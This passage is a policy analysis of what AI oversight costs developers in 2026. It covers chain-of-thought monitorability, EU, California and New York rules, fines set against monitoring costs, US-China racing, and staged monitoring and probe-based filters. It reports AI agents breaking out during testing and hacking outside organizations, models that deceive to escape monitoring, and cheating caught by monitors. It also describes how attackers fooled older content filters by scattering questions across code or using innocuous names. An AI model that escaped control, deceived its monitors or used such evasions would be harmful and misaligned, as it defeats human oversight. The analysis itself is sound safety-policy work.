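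The Code also requires "appropriate" monitoring after release. It lists 11 possible methods, including watching chains of thought that the company hides from customers. Independent evaluators must get free access to the chains of thought, but only "if available", so a developer whose model doesn't produce them has none to provide. The company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Because the deadline starts only when the company learns this, it has a slight reason to monitor less.

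Process checks are optional under the Code. It mentions legible reasoning traces as one way to make an evaluation more trustworthy, and transparency into a model's reasoning as one possible safeguard, but a company can choose others.

Under the Code's strictest rule, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must explain why, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If the explanation depends on reading the model's chain of thought, the company should list a loss of readability as one of those conditions. This could constrain OpenAI, which has called monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and could base its explanation on other safeguards. Martino Lena objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that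 the Office is enforcing definitions over which it has little power.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also update the framework every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025).

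SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from its own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The developer must also report any case in which a model deceives it to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law doesn't require readable reasoning, process checks or any particular kind of monitoring.

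Because a company must follow its framework, including a voluntary promise in it can make that promise a legal duty. If OpenAI put a minimum monitorability score into its framework, California could fine it for releasing a model that scored lower. OpenAI's actual promise gives no number, so it would be very hard to enforce even if it were in the framework. The law may also encourage vagueness, since a company can't easily break a framework that contains no numbers. The law also allows a company to weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

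New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended, and the amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. They removed a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the legislature had included in its original version. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

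| | EU AI Act, for signers of the Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Process checks | Optional | Not required | Not required |
| Monitoring | "Appropriate" monitoring after release | No set method | No set method |
| Disclosure of less legible reasoning | To the AI Office, if it materially affects risk | Not specifically | Not specifically |
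| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws requires a developer to keep its model's reasoning readable, and only the EU's Code specifically asks companies to disclose a loss of legibility. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes developers' public disclosures about monitorability as voluntary. The paper checks Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI against five indicators. All three companies fully reported how much a monitor improves when it can read the chain of thought, but only partly reported the other four indicators.

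### Fines compared with the cost of monitoring

The largest fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. If the developer spent €10 billion a year on computing power and monitored half of it, with the 20% overhead that OpenAI estimates, monitoring would cost €1 billion a year. A developer that cared only about minimizing these costs would rather pay the maximum fine every year than monitor its models.

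If the developer monitored only a tenth of its computing, monitoring would cost €200 million, and a 33% yearly chance of the maximum fine would be enough to justify that cost. The table gives the expected fine for several chances of enforcement, and its last column shows how much computing the developer could monitor for the same money.

| Yearly chance of the maximum fine | Expected fine | Computing it could monitor at a 20% overhead |
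|---|---|---|
| 5% | €30 million | €150 million |
| 10% | €60 million | €300 million |
| 25% | €150 million | €750 million |
| 50% | €300 million | €1.5 billion |
| 100% | €600 million | €3 billion |

If the fine is 3% of turnover and monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, monitoring costs more than the fine whenever that computing costs more than 15% of turnover, even if the fine were certain. Many frontier developers could be in this position because they spend so much on computing.

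The fine also looks small in the two-firm example. Each firm starts with sales of 50 points, so 3% of its turnover is 1.5 points, well below the 4 points needed. Even a certain fine would raise the largest performance loss a firm accepts only from 3% to 3.75%. This calculation slightly understates the fine's effect, because the fine comes entirely out of profit, whereas a firm that loses a sale also saves the cost of serving the customer. If half of each sale were profit, the fine would count double and the firm would accept a loss of up to 4.5%, still short of the 5% in the example.

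A lower risk of being fined is enough to justify oversight when the oversight already recovers most of its cost. If monitoring saved the developer €900 million a year by preventing accidents and catching faulty training, the expected fine would only have to cover the remaining €100 million, and a 17% chance of being fined would be enough. However, the Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would probably reserve the maximum for serious or repeated violations.

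Disclosure is much cheaper than monitoring. If preparing a model report cost €2 million, a 1% chance of the maximum fine would justify it, because the expected loss would be €6 million. The EU's fines are therefore large enough to get a developer to report that its model has become harder to read, but often too small to get it to pay for keeping the model readable.

The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model may worry developers more than a fine. If a quarter of this developer's sales were in the EU, losing them for three months would cost €1.25 billion in revenue, about twice the maximum fine. The Commission would presumably be reluctant to use this power, because European customers would also lose the model.

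In California, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to publish a framework or report an incident, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in $1 million about every half hour. Steptoe also mentions the loss of customers' goodwill, which is probably a larger deterrent for a company of this size.

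### The EU's investigations and the research exemption

The chance of a fine depends on whether the EU enforces the AI Act, and there is little evidence on this yet. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself and request corrective measures.

The EU's AI rules faced their first enforcement test after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out and hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into the incidents. The Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the agents had hit any organizations based in the EU. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that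 formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defense may be that the Act doesn't cover the breakouts, because both happened during testing and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were disputing whether the Act covers these cases. OpenAI can add that its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

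There are reasonable arguments on the other side. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code treats managing risk as a duty throughout a model's life, including development before release, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law. The exclusion also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it fits poorly when an agent breaks out by accident and hacks real companies. Ansari cites legal research that the Act applies to systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but finds that nobody has worked out how the Act's duties apply to them in practice.

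This matters for oversight because most of what OpenAI gave up in 2026 was in its internal research. If the exemption covers that research, the EU's fine adds nothing to the expected penalty where developers give up the most for oversight. Developers would then also be free to drop readable reasoning first in models that only their own staff use. California's much smaller penalties do apply to the internal use of models, but the state keeps summaries of those risk assessments confidential, according to the legislative analysis.

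Too few staff could also lower the chance of a fine. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led drafting of that part of the Code wrote that the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people. They also worried that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, which would make violations much easier to detect.

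Even one fine could change how other developers estimate their own risk of being fined. If the developer in the example had put its yearly chance of a maximum fine at 5% and raised it to 25% after seeing a rival pay, its expected fine would rise from €30 million to €150 million. If the Commission investigated and then decided that research was exempt, developers might reasonably put the chance of a fine for anything they do before release close to zero.

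Another gap is that the thresholds count only training compute. In Ansari's example, a capability might take 10^26 operations of training in one design but only 10^24 in another that does more computing each time someone uses it. The second model would fall below both the EU and California thresholds. This loophole may help oversight, because OpenAI found that smaller models that reason for longer are easier to monitor. It probably has little effect on the leading developers, whose best models are well above the thresholds.

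### Bills in the US Congress

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to keep their models' reasoning readable or to report when it becomes less readable. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to take part in a federal testing program before releasing an advanced model. A developer that didn't comply would owe at least $1 million a day, or at least $365 million over a year, which is far closer to the EU's maximum fine than to California's. The bill would let the government ask for a model's weights and details of its architecture, but it wouldn't require a readable chain of thought.

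Anthropic has circulated a confidential draft of an AI safety bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the draft, outside evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

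A loss of readable reasoning would almost never meet that standard on its own. It makes danger harder to see, so the government would have less evidence to show the court. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite. The draft doesn't suggest that Anthropic is eager for a regulator that could easily stop its models, though a company might propose a weak bill because it thinks a stronger one can't pass. A month earlier, Anthropic had committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so the draft would require less than the company had already promised to do voluntarily.

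The November elections improved the prospects for a federal law. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, from the news site Transformer, judged strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

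Some members of Congress already care about readability. A letter cited by Davies and Bearman shows that Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed Altman about Astra after OpenAI released it and called for a risk assessment. A federal duty to report monitorability seems more likely than a duty to preserve it, because reporting would cost companies little and build on what California and the EU already require.

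### Naming a technique or setting a result

A law that went further than disclosure could require a specific technique, such as a written chain of thought or a limit on how many times a model may loop. It could instead require a result, such as monitors catching a set share of harmful actions, and let the developer decide how to achieve it.

It is easier to check whether a company uses a technique than whether its oversight works. An inspector with access to the code could quickly count a model's loops. But developers could get around a ban on looping by stacking more layers. A rule that names a technique could also stay in force after the technique stops being useful. Pachocki and colleagues expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring, and the AI Security Institute finds that this is already happening. If a law required developers to keep their chains of thought anyway,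 they might spend years paying to produce text that was of little use to monitors.

Laws change more slowly than AI models. The Code's drafters recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. The warning by Korbak and colleagues came 14 months before the release of Astra, so a technique could go from promising to obsolete between two reviews.

Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that the right policy depends on how much developers lose by keeping their models monitorable, compared with what society gains. If developers lose little, publishing test results may be enough. If they lose a lot, it may take a law or an international agreement. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post about the same report, one of the three was undecided, guessing that readable reasoning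 was still worth trying to preserve but adding that the risk of policy backfiring "does seem real".

A law that requires a particular result avoids much of this risk. In the coding experiment by Baker and colleagues, the monitor caught 60% of cheating without the chain of thought and 95% with it. If a law required monitors to catch 90% of cheating in tests like these, developers would have to keep the chain of thought readable for now. They could switch to a method that examines a model's internal activity once that method reached 90%. The law would also reward research into more efficient oversight, because a developer that found a more efficient way to reach 90% could keep the savings. The Code partly reflects this approach by recognizing companies that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

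The result is hard to measure. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating in tests might catch far less in real use, and developers could tune their monitors to the tests. Davies and Bearman chose to specify what developers should report rather than which test they should run, partly to make such tuning harder. That flexibility suits disclosure but would weaken a legal minimum, because a developer could pick the test that its monitor passes most easily. Regulators would need secret tests and would have to replace them often. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have developers share how different architectures and training methods affect monitoring, which would give regulators some of the evidence they need.

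Another option is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Shah and Dragan under which readable chains of thought would be the default, and a developer that moved away from them would have to show that its model was no harder to monitor. OpenAI would have had trouble releasing Astra under such a rule because it had found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. It would have had to show that its other monitoring made up for the decrease.

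A law could also require readable reasoning only while it remains useful. Usefulness could be measured by how much better a monitor does when it can read the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman suggest giving less priority to preserving chains of thought if that gap shrinks, but they note that it can shrink because other monitoring has improved or because the chain of thought has become too poor to help. A developer could therefore escape the requirement by making its model's chain of thought worse. It would be safer to end the requirement only when monitors that don't use the chain of thought catch as much as the best monitors that use it catch today. In the coding experiment, monitors that see only actions would have to raise their detection rate from 60% to 95%.

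## Competition between countries

A government can make its own developers pay for oversight, but it has much less power over developers in a rival country. Opponents of slowing down often build an argument on this:

1. Oversight slows the developers that accept it.
2. The leading country's lead is too short to absorb the delay.
3. The rival country will not accept a similar delay.

Some US politicians conclude that developers in the leading country should not accept the performance loss from oversight. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). President Trump rejected a slowdown for much the same reason (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

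Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless losing the lead is worse than the accidents that oversight would prevent. A country should accept the delay when

reduction in accident risk × harm of an accident > rise in the chance of being overtaken × harm of being overtaken

If a disaster and being overtaken by another country would be equally harmful, oversight that cuts the risk of a disaster by 5 percentage points is worth up to a 5-point rise in the chance of being overtaken. Anthropic considers the harm of being overtaken very large and argues that democracies must lead in AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination and why it should matter so much more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. Nobody has good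 numbers for either harm, but it is easier to estimate how long oversight would delay a developer and how large a country's lead is.

### How much of the lead oversight would use up

Some kinds of oversight barely slow a developer. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that safety testing might add 0.1% to the cost of training GPT-6. People at AI labs suggested 1%, after counting staff, complexity and delay. If all of that 1% were computing power, and the developer's supply grew 2.5-fold a year, the delay would be about four days. By the same calculation, monitoring that added 20% to all of a developer's computing would delay it by 2.4 months. Giving up a design as efficient as the ones Kahn described might delay it by nine months or more, though that figure is very uncertain.

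According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A delay of 2.4 months would take up about a third of the average lead, or 60% of the shortest one. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 and its extra monitoring together delayed it by perhaps 50 days. American developers could therefore accept delays like these and stay ahead, but they might lose their lead if they gave up a much more efficient design.

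Other estimates make the US lead look smaller. Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Three months later, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap had fallen from 9% in May to 6% in June. The two organisations must be measuring different things, since Stanford's earlier figure was less than half of Bloomberg's record low. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. These percentages don't convert directly into months, because a 3% gap could take anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year to close.

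Estimates of the gap in months also depend on the method. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose the best American model scored 100 in January and 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 105 in August. The gap is seven months measured from the January model, three months measured from the May model, and five months if a straight line joins the two American scores. Someone who wanted the American lead to look too short to give any of it up for oversight could cite the three-month figure without misstating any numbers.

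The lead may be growing again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and linked this to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. But Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026.

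A delay in the United States might also slow China down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies paced their development, Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If a 2.4-month American delay slowed China by half as much, the American lead would shrink by only 1.2 months. The actual effect on China is unknown, and it would be smaller if the crackdown on distillation worked.

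### What China has refused and what it already does

China's government has rejected calls to slow down. Its foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering", as Leicht and Singer (2026) noted in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's September essay, which set out his plan for pacing, also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. In Global Times, a state newspaper, Qi quoted Chinese experts who thought that the Americans calling for a slowdown and those opposing one shared the aim of containing China.

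This is weaker evidence than it looks that China would refuse a mutual delay, because the proposal came from an American company that also wanted to cut off China's supply of chips. Singer thinks China's position may well change as Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The American government has also refused to slow down, so a Chinese official could make the same three-premise argument with the countries reversed.

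A country can refuse a slowdown and still require oversight. China has regulated public chatbots since 2023, and providers of many such services must pass a security assessment before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. These rules place a real burden on developers, but they test a model's outputs, largely for forbidden content, so a model could pass even if nobody could read its reasoning.

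Chinese bodies have also written about more extreme dangers. The second version of a national AI safety framework, published in September 2025, covers the risk that people lose control of AI. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk management framework for frontier models the same year. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance.

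Chinese AI companies have a poor record on international promises so far. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, but none was among the 12 signers with a published safety policy in METR's 2025 count. Five signers from other countries hadn't published one either, so the failure isn't limited to Chinese companies.

Some Chinese developers have been more open than their American rivals about showing their models' reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 and several later open-weight models show their reasoning in full, while OpenAI hides its models' full chains of thought from customers. An early version of R1 mixed languages in its chain of thought, so DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping to one language. According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, this slightly lowered performance, but the company accepted the loss to make the reasoning easier to read.

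Such openness gives less protection than it might seem to. Rewarding a model for how its chain of thought looks can make that chain of thought less reliable for monitoring, though a reward for using one language is probably fairly harmless. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without a monitor, or retrain it until its reasoning is misleading. Chinese developers are also experimenting with designs whose reasoning is harder to read. ByteDance researchers worked on the looped model Ouro, and a lab at the recruitment company Boss Zhipin built Nanbeige 4.2.

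A shortage of chips could make Chinese developers less willing to accept the performance costs of oversight. Bloomberg Intelligence describes American labs as relying on plentiful Nvidia chips, and Chinese firms as taking a leaner approach that may give up some performance. A developer with few chips gains more from a design that saves computing power, and will find it harder to spare 20% of that power for monitoring. It is unclear how much Chinese developers spend on monitoring their own agents, or how carefully they keep their reward systems away from the chain of thought. It is therefore too strong to claim either that China would never accept an oversight cost or that it already accepts costs like OpenAI's.

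### Races between states

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model states competing to build a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. Each state trades safety against performance. Better performance makes winning more likely but does not guarantee it, whereas in the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. In their terms, a race is more decisive when a small lead in performance brings a larger chance of victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also compare races in which capabilities are unknown, known only to the state that has them, or public.

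More decisive races are usually more dangerous in the model, because a small cut in safety gives a state a larger gain in its chance of winning. People who argue that a lead of a few months would settle the balance of power are describing a very decisive race, where states have the most reason to neglect safety. If a small lead would have little effect on the balance of power, a country can give up some of its lead to improve safety.

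Public information about capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous. A state that learns its rival is far away can relax, but one that learns its rival is close may cut corners. Suppose the risk of disaster is 50% when neither state knows where it stands, 80% when both know the race is close, and 10% when both know it isn't. If p is the chance that the race is close, disclosure lowers the expected risk when

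80p + 10(1 − p) < 50

or when p is below about 57%. The United States and China already know roughly how close they are, since both countries' companies sell models that anyone can test. Most of the harm from revealing a close race has probably been done. They know much less about each other's unreleased models and safeguards.

Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is high and firms can't see clearly whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each side carries on hoping the other will give up first. The problem is probably worse between governments that hide their most sensitive projects from each other.

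Falling behind may also make a competitor less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect in a simplified race. The experiment can't show how a government would behave, but it is a reason to doubt that a longer American lead would make the whole race safer. American developers might use the extra time for oversight while Chinese developers cut corners to catch up.

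### Building AI to defend against AI

"An Alien Mind" gives a better reason for speed than national prestige. Pachocki writes that the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. An agent trained to do harm may do more than its operator intended, and AI could also help people engineer pathogens. Pachocki thinks people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act, and invent new kinds of protection.

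The argument depends on defenders having better models than attackers for long enough to use them. If attackers get a capability seven months after defenders, delaying defenders by 2.4 months leaves them 4.6 months to find and repair weaknesses. Losing that time is serious for a hospital or power company that needs all seven months.

But the loss is smaller if the developer delays training the next model while defenders use the current one. Pachocki himself describes a narrow window for using the best models already available to tighten security. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies, so a developer can also help defenders without a general release.

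The defence argument also applies only to models that people can trust. A security agent needs deep access to the systems it protects, so a misaligned one would be well placed to attack them. If a developer relies on monitoring to find out whether its agent is aligned, skipping that monitoring to finish sooner could leave those systems less secure. Pachocki warns against letting the need for defence become "an excuse for recklessness" and calls it absurd to race ahead regardless of the consequences. He wants governments to make international coordination on AI development a top priority.

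### When governments press developers

Governments have pushed developers both toward and away from oversight. The US government lifted export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards, according to a video published with Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026). Losing foreign customers can hurt a developer far more than a fine. In the two-firm example, if a quarter of a firm's 50 points came from abroad, the threat of losing them would raise the largest performance loss it accepts from 3% to 9.25%. Such a threat increases oversight only if the government demands oversight, and it could just as easily demand something else.

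Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was mainly about what a customer may do with a model, and had little to do with whether anyone can follow the model's reasoning. But a ban on fully autonomous weapons is a form of oversight, because it keeps a person in charge of the decision to use force, and the government tried to penalize Anthropic for keeping it. Singer notes that, despite the tension, companies such as Anthropic still power much of the government's adoption of advanced AI. This dependence limits which threats the government can easily carry out.

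Governments can also prevent developers from adopting shared limits. Leicht expects the Trump administration to make an industry agreement on pacing harder to carry out, and mentions arguments that the president could use antitrust law to stop it. The developers' own government, rather than a Chinese competitor, might then be the main obstacle to a shared limit.

### Agreements and how to check them

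The United States and China have started with a modest agreement. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the same account from the Chinese side. Before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither country promised to slow AI development or to keep its models' reasoning readable.

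A channel for reporting AI incidents still gives both governments a small reason to want oversight, because a country can't warn its rival about a rogue agent that nobody has noticed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, a government embarrassed by an incident could decide it wasn't serious enough to report.

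On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Neither the United States nor China had signed the Paris Call two weeks earlier. An analysis from Fudan University describes Anthropic's idea of a pause as one in which leading labs in several countries would stop under the same conditions, with effective verification. The plan could hardly work without both the United States and China.

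Verification matters more between countries than between companies because a country could gain much more by cheating. In the two-firm example, a rival had to catch more than 40% of cheating for an agreement to hold. If a country would gain nine times as much from undetected cheating as it would lose if the agreement collapsed, its rival would have to catch more than 90%.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* points to nuclear agreements, in which verification technology let countries cooperate without relying on trust alone. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have asked for tools to pace automated AI research, but Singer calls the science of verification "nascent". The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.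 The two governments could start both before they agree to any limit.

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are used for. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power, and chips that report their location could help expose smuggling. Inspectors could use job logs like those Dean and Larsen proposed to tell whether a company was training a new model or serving customers, provided nobody could alter the logs.

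Checking that a rival's models were still open to oversight would be much harder than counting its chips. A chip count doesn't reveal whether a developer has trained its model to hide its intentions, and neither government would want the other's inspectors reading its training code. The two countries could run agreed monitorability tests on a model inside a sealed facility that releases only the scores. Both would have to trust the facility, and they would need a way to confirm that the model tested there was the one the developer used.

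## Making added oversight nearly free

If an oversight feature reduces performance only slightly (by less than 3% in the two-firm example), each developer does better by keeping it, whatever its rivals do. At a loss of 3.2%, a firm that expects its rival to drop the feature gets 49.6 points by keeping it and 50 by dropping it. At 2.8%, it gets 50.4 by keeping it. Persuading firms that their rivals will keep the feature can't replace this small reduction in the loss, because at 3.2% even a firm that fully trusts its rival gains by dropping it. But after a much larger reduction, from 5% to 3.2%, both firms would still drop the feature.

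Most of the cheaper methods use more computing power rather than reducing quality, and a developer can pass that expense on to customers as a higher price. In Demirer and colleagues' data, a 10% higher price was associated with slightly more than 10% less usage. By that estimate, a firm with 50% of the market would lose about 10 percentage points of market share if it raised its prices by 20% to pay for monitoring, and about 3.5 points if it raised them by 7%. A firm willing to lose up to 6 points for monitoring would therefore accept the 7% increase but not the 20% one.

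### Staged monitoring

In staged monitoring, a cheap detector checks everything a model does and passes suspicious cases to an expensive investigator, usually a capable model that can read the whole record of a task.

overhead = cost of the detector + (share of cases passed on × cost of investigating a case)

Suppose a detector adds 1% to the cost of all traffic and flags 2% of it for investigation, and that investigating a case costs three times as much as the original work. Oversight then adds 1% + (2% × 3) = 7% to the cost of the work, whereas investigating everything would add 300%.

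Most of that 7% pays for the investigator, so the detector's false alarms matter more than its price. Halving the detector's cost would save half a percentage point, while halving the number of cases it passes on would save three points. If misbehavior is rare, nearly all of those cases are harmless. Suppose 100 tasks in a million involve serious misbehavior. The detector passes on 20,000 tasks, at least 19,900 of them harmless. If the investigator wrongly confirms 1% of these, staff have to deal with about 200 false alarms and at most 100 real cases.

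The developer loses some detection, because cases that the detector misses never reach the investigator. If the detector catches 90% of misbehavior and the investigator recognizes 90% of what it receives, the system catches 81%.

OpenAI said in August that it runs probes of a model's internal activity on every token the model writes and passes possible problems to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers: the probes, a model that reviews flagged cases, an agent that investigates them, and a further automated investigation. People then respond to whatever remains.

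OpenAI's overhead of roughly 20% is nearly three times the figure in the example. If its detectors added 1%, the total would reach 20% when just under 5% of the work was passed on to checks that used four times as much compute as the work itself. OpenAI is absorbing the cost for now, although it doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted. A lower overhead would give OpenAI less reason to cut the monitoring under that pressure.

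### How Anthropic cut the cost of its filters

Anthropic has published better figures on how quickly such costs can fall. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which block help with dangerous weapons, added 23.7% to the cost of running a model in early 2025. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a much cheaper replacement.

The older filters judged the request and the answer separately, so an attacker could scatter a forbidden question across several functions in computer code, or have the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavorings. The researchers replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer alongside the request. The new filter was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

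Anthropic then put a smaller filter in front of the larger one. The small filter cost about a third as much to run and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the pair cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger filter on everything. Anthropic cut the total cost by a factor of 5.4, and more of that saving came from a newer model and a more efficient pipeline than from using two stages.

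The largest saving came from replacing the small filter with a linear probe. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

The x's are the model's internal numbers, and the developer finds the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on labelled examples. The model already computes the x's, so the probe adds only the final sum. Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Running the small 4B version of Gemma as a separate filter would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

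In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the decision combines both scores. The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions in the test.

| System | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
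| Older filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is relative to the cost of the older filters, not the cost of running the model. If the older filters still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the new system would add less than 1%. This is a rough estimate, because the older filters in this comparison weren't identical to those of 2025.

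The improvement in refusals is smaller than the comparison with 2025 suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older filters in their own comparison refused only 0.073%. The probe system also refused slightly more than the version without a probe, and the probe by itself flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate filters did. A chemist might therefore have harmless questions refused, a problem most customers would never notice. The counts of weaknesses are too small to rank the three newer systems, though all three look safer than the old one.

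Even so, Anthropic reduced the overhead of this safeguard by about 97% without any obvious loss of protection. The task was fairly easy because its researchers could specify forbidden content in advance and generate as many examples as they needed. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, a research roundup, compares the system with a similar one at Google DeepMind that monitors for help with hacking. Known attacks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method DeepMind tried. The roundup also notes that both systems look for misuse by customers, and that neither addresses a model that learns to evade the probe during reinforcement learning.

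### Random audits

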